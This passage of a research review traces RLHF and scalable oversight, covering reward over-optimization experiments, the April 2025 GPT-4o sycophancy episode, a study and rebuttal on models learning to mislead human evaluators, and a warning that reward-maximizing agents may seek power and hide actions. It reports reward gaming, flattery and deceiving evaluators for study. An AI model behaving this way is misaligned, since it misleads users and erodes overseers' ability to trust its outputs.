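Training the largest InstructGPT model by reinforcement learning took about 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations a second), compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Yet labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large.

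It was less clear what the rankings measured. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to prioritize helpfulness to the user when collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The policy was therefore trained to a somewhat different standard from the one used to evaluate it. As in 2017, there was no slower review of the contractors' answers to catch responses that were persuasive but wrong.

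### Could an expensive overseer compete?

Ordinary contractors were affordable, but Christiano's longer-term plan needed an overseer more capable than the agent being trained. In a 2019 online discussion, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, asked why such an overseer would not make the method too expensive compared with rivals that used simpler reward functions.

Christiano replied that the extra computation is acceptable only if evaluations are rare enough. If the overseer takes ten times as much computation to run as the policy, it has to evaluate fewer than one in ten of the policy's episodes, and he pointed to semi-supervised reinforcement learning as the way to do this. He added that even a tenfold slowdown might matter little compared with giving up reinforcement learning altogether, depending on how well reinforcement learning worked.

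Dai then asked whether Christiano had any intuition that semi-supervised reinforcement learning could keep up with the ordinary kind. He also argued that an agent with a simple reward function can represent it accurately and test many possible actions against it. An agent whose overseer is ten times its size can hold only a rough model of the overseer, and each test against that model uses computation that the agent could have used to search for better actions. Another commenter doubted that a few evaluations contain enough information for any algorithm to identify the true reward.

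In a separate discussion of his scheme for training agents in stages, Christiano aimed for an overhead of about 10%. If the overseer takes ten times as many resources to run as the policy, it can evaluate only one episode in a hundred. He thought this could work if most of what an agent has to learn is how to affect its environment, since learning that needs no rewards, but he wrote that whether it is possible "is a big open question".

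InstructGPT is encouraging on one point, because pretraining showed that a model can learn most of what it needs without rewards. It does not answer Dai's second worry, because its overseers were people whose judgments a six-billion-parameter reward model could predict fairly well. Nobody had shown that a small model could predict the judgments of a much more capable overseer.

### How over-optimization works

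Experiments with frozen reward models on Atari had shown that a policy can score higher on its reward model while getting worse at the task. Stiennon and colleagues found the same problem, called over-optimization, in summarization. As they let the policy move further from its starting point, people at first liked its summaries more and then less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Measuring over-optimization precisely requires many evaluations of policies at every stage of training, which is expensive when people do the evaluating.

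Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), all at OpenAI, got around this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by replacing the person with a large reward model. According to lecture slides from Lambert's course on RLHF, a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stands in for human preferences, and smaller proxy models learn from its labels. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues held back a tenth of them for testing. They then trained policies to score well on a proxy and used the gold model to score the results.

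This is close to the experiment called for in the post. A trusted evaluation provides a limited number of labels, a learned estimate fills the gaps, and the policy has no direct access to the trusted evaluation. The gold model was also five times the size of the main policy, which had 1.2 billion parameters, so it resembles the expensive overseer Dai had in mind.

Gao and colleagues used two ways to optimize against the proxy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The other way was reinforcement learning. To compare them, they measured how far each had moved the policy from its starting point, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero when two policies give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ. Their variable d is its square root:

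d = √KL(trained policy, starting policy).

The gold score, measured from the starting policy's own score, then followed one of two simple curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here R is the gain in gold score, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, α measures how much the first steps of optimization help, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors begin to cancel the benefit. When β is positive, both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The peak is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

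For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, where the gain is 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25. The KL divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so this peak corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. At d = 5 the gain has fallen to zero, although the proxy's score has kept rising. If a better proxy halves β to 0.1, the gain at d = 2.5 increases to 1.875 and the peak moves to d = 5. Reaching that peak would require choosing the best of about 200 billion answers, so best-of-n would never reach it in practice.

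Larger proxies did better. For best-of-n, α rose and β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its size. For reinforcement learning, α was the same for every proxy size and only β fell. With a larger proxy, the policy could therefore go further before its gold score began to fall, and that score peaked higher.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and optimizing against them brought almost no gain. Above that level, more data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimization, and large proxies generally benefited more. Gao and colleagues warned that the threshold might be peculiar to their setup, since it disagreed with some of OpenAI's other results. Still, a learner with only 200 careful labels would have been far below it, which is a reason to take seriously the worry that a handful of evaluations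 may not contain enough information.

The policy with six billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller one because it started from a better position. It did not over-optimize more, and its gold score peaked at about the same distance from the starting policy. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy, like the one Ziegler and colleagues had used, did not raise the gold score at a given distance, and in these experiments it worked like stopping optimization early.

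Reinforcement learning also moved the policy further from its starting point than best-of-n did for a similar effect, with about ten times the KL divergence according to Lambert. KL divergence is therefore a poor guide for comparing the amount of over-optimization across different methods.

The gold model is an imperfect stand-in for the careful reviewer in Christiano's argument. Like the proxies, it scores an answer in a single pass, with no investigation of what happened afterwards. It is also a neural network of the same family as the proxies, so they may match its scores more easily than a person's judgements. The experiment measures what happens when a policy exploits errors in a proxy's estimate of the gold score, but not what happens when a policy deceives the reviewer who supplies the ground truth.

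The labels also all came from before the policy's training, whereas the post's random version would have kept supplying them as behaviour changed. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula would imply if researchers instead divided the same distance into k equal stages and trained a new proxy on fresh labels at each one. If α and β stayed the same throughout, the curve for reinforcement learning would become

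R(d) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k),

so each extra stage would offset part of the loss. The assumption is generous. Later proxies have to tell apart answers that are all fairly good, which may be harder than telling good answers from bad ones, and every stage needs another set of labels from the overseer.

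## 2023 to 2026: user approval as reward, and the return of scarce expert judgement

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, Christiano looked back on his part in developing RLHF. He had always expected simple versions of it to run into trouble, because people struggle to judge the consequences of what an AI does, and an AI that turned on its overseers might leave them no time to respond. But the remedies that interested him also relied on expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought training on such judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in how it might fail. He hoped a working system would change that. He had considered using only synthetic feedback, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing.

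Christiano considered the work on RLHF a success because it fixed common faults in language models, gave researchers real systems in which to study harder problems, and supplied components for more ambitious methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a human judge. He also warned against counting every improvement in RLHF as progress on alignment.

Critics objected that RLHF had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. One argued that ChatGPT owed most of its success to RLHF and had prompted about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that imitating good conversations would have worked about as well, that others would have developed RLHF anyway, and that ChatGPT caught on because it was easy to use and far better than the public expected. He guessed that its release had brought very powerful AI closer by 1 to 4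 weeks, while the critic guessed 8 to 16. They disagreed mainly about whether imitation could have replaced RLHF. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, apparently trained without RLHF, later behaved erratically in public. The critic took this as evidence that imitation could not have replaced RLHF, but others thought Microsoft had trained the chatbot badly.

By 2026 Christiano was much more worried about reinforcement learning itself. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned that training agents to get as much reward as they can could lead them to seek power and hide what they had done, in pursuit of goals that merely correlate with reward. He thought recent incidents showed that the danger was more than theoretical, and he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said he expected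 better graders and fixes for reward exploits to help for the next few generations of models. He did not give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

### Thumbs-up as a reward button

The closest real parallel to the reward button came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

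OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

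OpenAI also has expert testers talk to each new model at length before release, and some of them said that this one felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, its other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released it because of the users' reaction and later called that the wrong decision.

User approval therefore influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it. The careful verdict, which would have supplied the reward in Christiano's scheme, came only after training, as advice.

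The case also differs from the 2016 warning. Clicks were one signal among several, and OpenAI thought that changes to the model's memory and training data might also have contributed. Its account contains no evidence that the model planned to manipulate anyone. Users may well have meant their thumbs-up, but an answer that pleases someone in the moment can still serve them badly. Flattery is one of the easiest ways to earn a thumbs-up without doing the task well, so the problem appeared in a fairly mild form, in a model that OpenAI could still replace within a day or so.

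OpenAI responded by promising to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, to test for sycophancy, and to let qualitative concerns block a release even when user tests look good. Long-term satisfaction is still a form of user approval, though it is harder to win with flattery. Letting testers block a release gives their careful judgement more influence over which models are released, but does not use it as the reward in training.

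### When the judge cannot check the answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025), Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported that after RLHF, their models became better at convincing human evaluators that the models' answers to reading and programming tasks were correct, but no better at the tasks.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, traced much of this to faults in the experiment. In the reading task, the code cut the stories so short that about 87% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason step by step. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas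 in the original experiment it had fallen slightly.

When they removed the restored text but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall, so the truncation alone does not explain the original result. They reran only one of the three experimental settings and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, so their view that the published effects are probably much too large is best supported for that one setting. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead and that this has caused problems in real products, but they distinguish user feedback from the paid annotators' feedback that standard RLHF relies on.

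### Where labels are still scarce

Developers don't need human judges when a program can check the work, for example by running tests on code or comparing an answer with a known solution. The program can easily label every episode, so the problem that Christiano posed in 2016 largely disappears. Ye and Benton (2026) credit this kind of training with substantial improvements in mathematics, logic puzzles and programming in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*.

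An automatic check can still be a poor proxy. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two easiest tests for each problem. For work such as diplomacy, moral philosophy or alignment research, no program can check the result properly, and few people may be able to. Two research teams tackled this shortage of experts in 2026, one by asking better questions and the other by getting more information from each answer.

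### Asking better questions

At Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a language model with nine billion parameters on choices between pairs of answers. They compared four algorithms:

- Offline RLHF collects every choice on answers from the starting policy, then fits a reward model and trains the policy against it.
- Periodic RLHF collects choices in blocks of 25,600, using answers from the latest policy, and retrains both models from scratch after each block.
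- Online RLHF updates both models after every 64 choices.
- Information-directed exploration adds active querying to online RLHF, by asking about the pairs of answers on which its estimates are most uncertain.

Earlier online algorithms tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small constant to the training signal, which is normally the predicted probability that an answer beats its rival, minus one half. An answer with a 70% chance of winning normally gets +0.2, and its rival gets −0.2. Adding 0.05 to both would change these to +0.25 and −0.15. Lowering the learning rate or stopping early also avoided the collapse, but gave worse results.

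One hundred small networks attached to the reward model measure its uncertainty. They start with different random weights but learn from the same choices, so their predictions should converge where the evidence is clear and differ where it is thin. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 answers, which form 120 pairs. The algorithm requests a choice on the pair for which the networks' predicted probabilities vary most.

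If every network gives the first answer a 50% chance of winning, the variance is zero because they agree. If half predict 90% and the other half 10%, the variance is 0.16, and the judge's choice is evidence for one half over the other. In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

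Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline RLHF trained on 200,000. This more than tenfold reduction combines two improvements. Online feedback and the more stable training together let online RLHF do much better than offline RLHF, even though it picked two of the 16 answers at random. Active querying, which chose the most uncertain pair instead, improved the results further. Asghari and colleagues call both gains enormous but give a figure only for the two together. A developer who already collects feedback in batches, as Stiennon and colleagues did in 2020, would see a smaller reduction than the comparison with offline RLHF suggests.

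Labels also went back to being a small fraction of the data, which they had not been with InstructGPT. The online algorithm generates about 32 answers for each choice it requests and shows the judge only two of them.

However, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, made the choices in place of a person and also scored the trained policies. It had learned from real human choices, and its answers included some randomness, but the experiment does not show that people's answers would bring the same saving. The simulated judge also imitates ordinary raters, so the results concern how to use fewer labels, not how to make each judgement more careful.

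Asghari and colleagues also project that a million choices would do as well as a billion used offline, a thousandfold saving. To get this figure, they fit the following curve to the win rate against the starting policy after n choices:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b).

The constants a and b differ between algorithms, so the number of offline labels needed to match n actively chosen ones grows as n^r, where r is the value of b for information-directed exploration divided by its value for offline RLHF. If 20,000 actively chosen labels match 200,000 offline ones and a million match a billion, r is about 2.2. If r were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold rather than 1,000-fold, so a modest error in the fit makes a large difference. The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts, so the offline curve extends to 5,000 labels per prompt.

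### Getting more from each judgement

Ye and Benton came closer to the setting of the 2016 post. They studied work that an expert can judge well, but not as fast as a model produces it. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small language model, wrote short stories. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 planned the first experiment for a proposed alignment research project. The expert in both was a stronger Claude model, which wrote a detailed critique of each piece it judged and gave the piece a score out of 100.

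The proxy was a reward model built from the same language model as the policy. The policy trained against the proxy for a while, then the expert judged some of the policy's latest work, and the proxy learned from those judgements before training resumed. To teach the proxy, Ye and Benton tested both adding guidance drawn from the critiques to its prompt and fine-tuning it to reproduce the expert's assessments.

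To measure success, they first trained each policy on the expert's own score for every piece of work. This took on the order of 100,000 judgements and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They then calculated what share of that improvement each method recovered. A method that raised story scores by 31 points, for example, recovered about 80%.

| How the proxy learned | Stories | Research plans |
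|---|---|---|
| No teaching from the expert | 8% | 39% |
| Guidance in its prompt | Up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer judgements | About 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on critiques and scores | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Putting guidance in the prompt used the fewest judgements, but for research plans it did no better than an untaught proxy. Most of the judgements were used to check the proxy rather than to teach it. Each set of guidance drew on ten critiques, while comparing the candidate sets took at least 800 judgements and each check for over-optimization took another 100.

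Fine-tuning worked much better, but only when the proxy learned from the critiques. Ye and Benton trained another proxy to predict only the expert's scores, using as many judgements as the run that recovered the full improvement on stories. After each update, this proxy agreed with the expert again on the policy's current stories, but within 200 training steps the policy was over-optimizing again. A proxy trained only on the critiques did as well as one trained on both critiques and scores.

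Critiques make each judgement more informative than the single number in Christiano's post, but the method still needed thousands of judgements. The lightest fine-tuning run for stories began with 3,000 and added 1,500 in each later round. If a human expert spent an hour on each, the first 3,000 would take about a year and a half of full-time work.

Fresh judgements also helped. Ye and Benton trained story-writing policies from scratch against the proxies saved after successive rounds. Proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the full improvement, but the first-round proxy, which had learned only from the untrained policy's stories, did not. Frozen reward models did better here than in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments.

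Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. They also measured success by the expert's score, so a policy that learned to fool the expert would appear to have improved. Their experiments support using a proxy to extend an expert's judgement, but do not test whether that judgement is sound.

### Why active querying helped in only one study

Active querying did not reliably help in 2017, and the 2026 results are also mixed. Asghari and colleagues found that it helped, but Ye and Benton found no benefit from choosing which critiques to guide the proxy with.

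Ye and Benton selected examples from a pool of about 100 pieces of work. They compared random selection with two alternatives: choosing the pieces whose ten proxy grades varied most, and choosing those on which the proxy and the expert disagreed most. Neither alternative brought the proxy's grades closer to the expert's. The second could not have reduced the number of expert judgements needed, because the expert had to grade the whole pool first.

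The designs differ in several ways that could explain the results. Asghari and colleagues chose between answers to the same prompt, so each choice directly concerned what the policy should write. They did this for thousands of prompts and used every choice to adjust the reward model's weights. Ye and Benton chose only five to ten examples for the proxy's prompt, and two prompts made from the same examples could differ more than prompts made from differently chosen examples.

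The measures of uncertainty also differed. Ten grades from one model may vary because the model grades erratically, and another example may do little to fix that. Disagreement among 100 separately trained networks is a better sign that more evidence would help. Asghari and colleagues also measured the quality of the trained policy, whereas Ye and Benton measured only how well the proxy agreed with the expert. Ye and Benton did not test selection with fine-tuning, where the proxy learns from thousands of critiques and the choice of examples might matter more.
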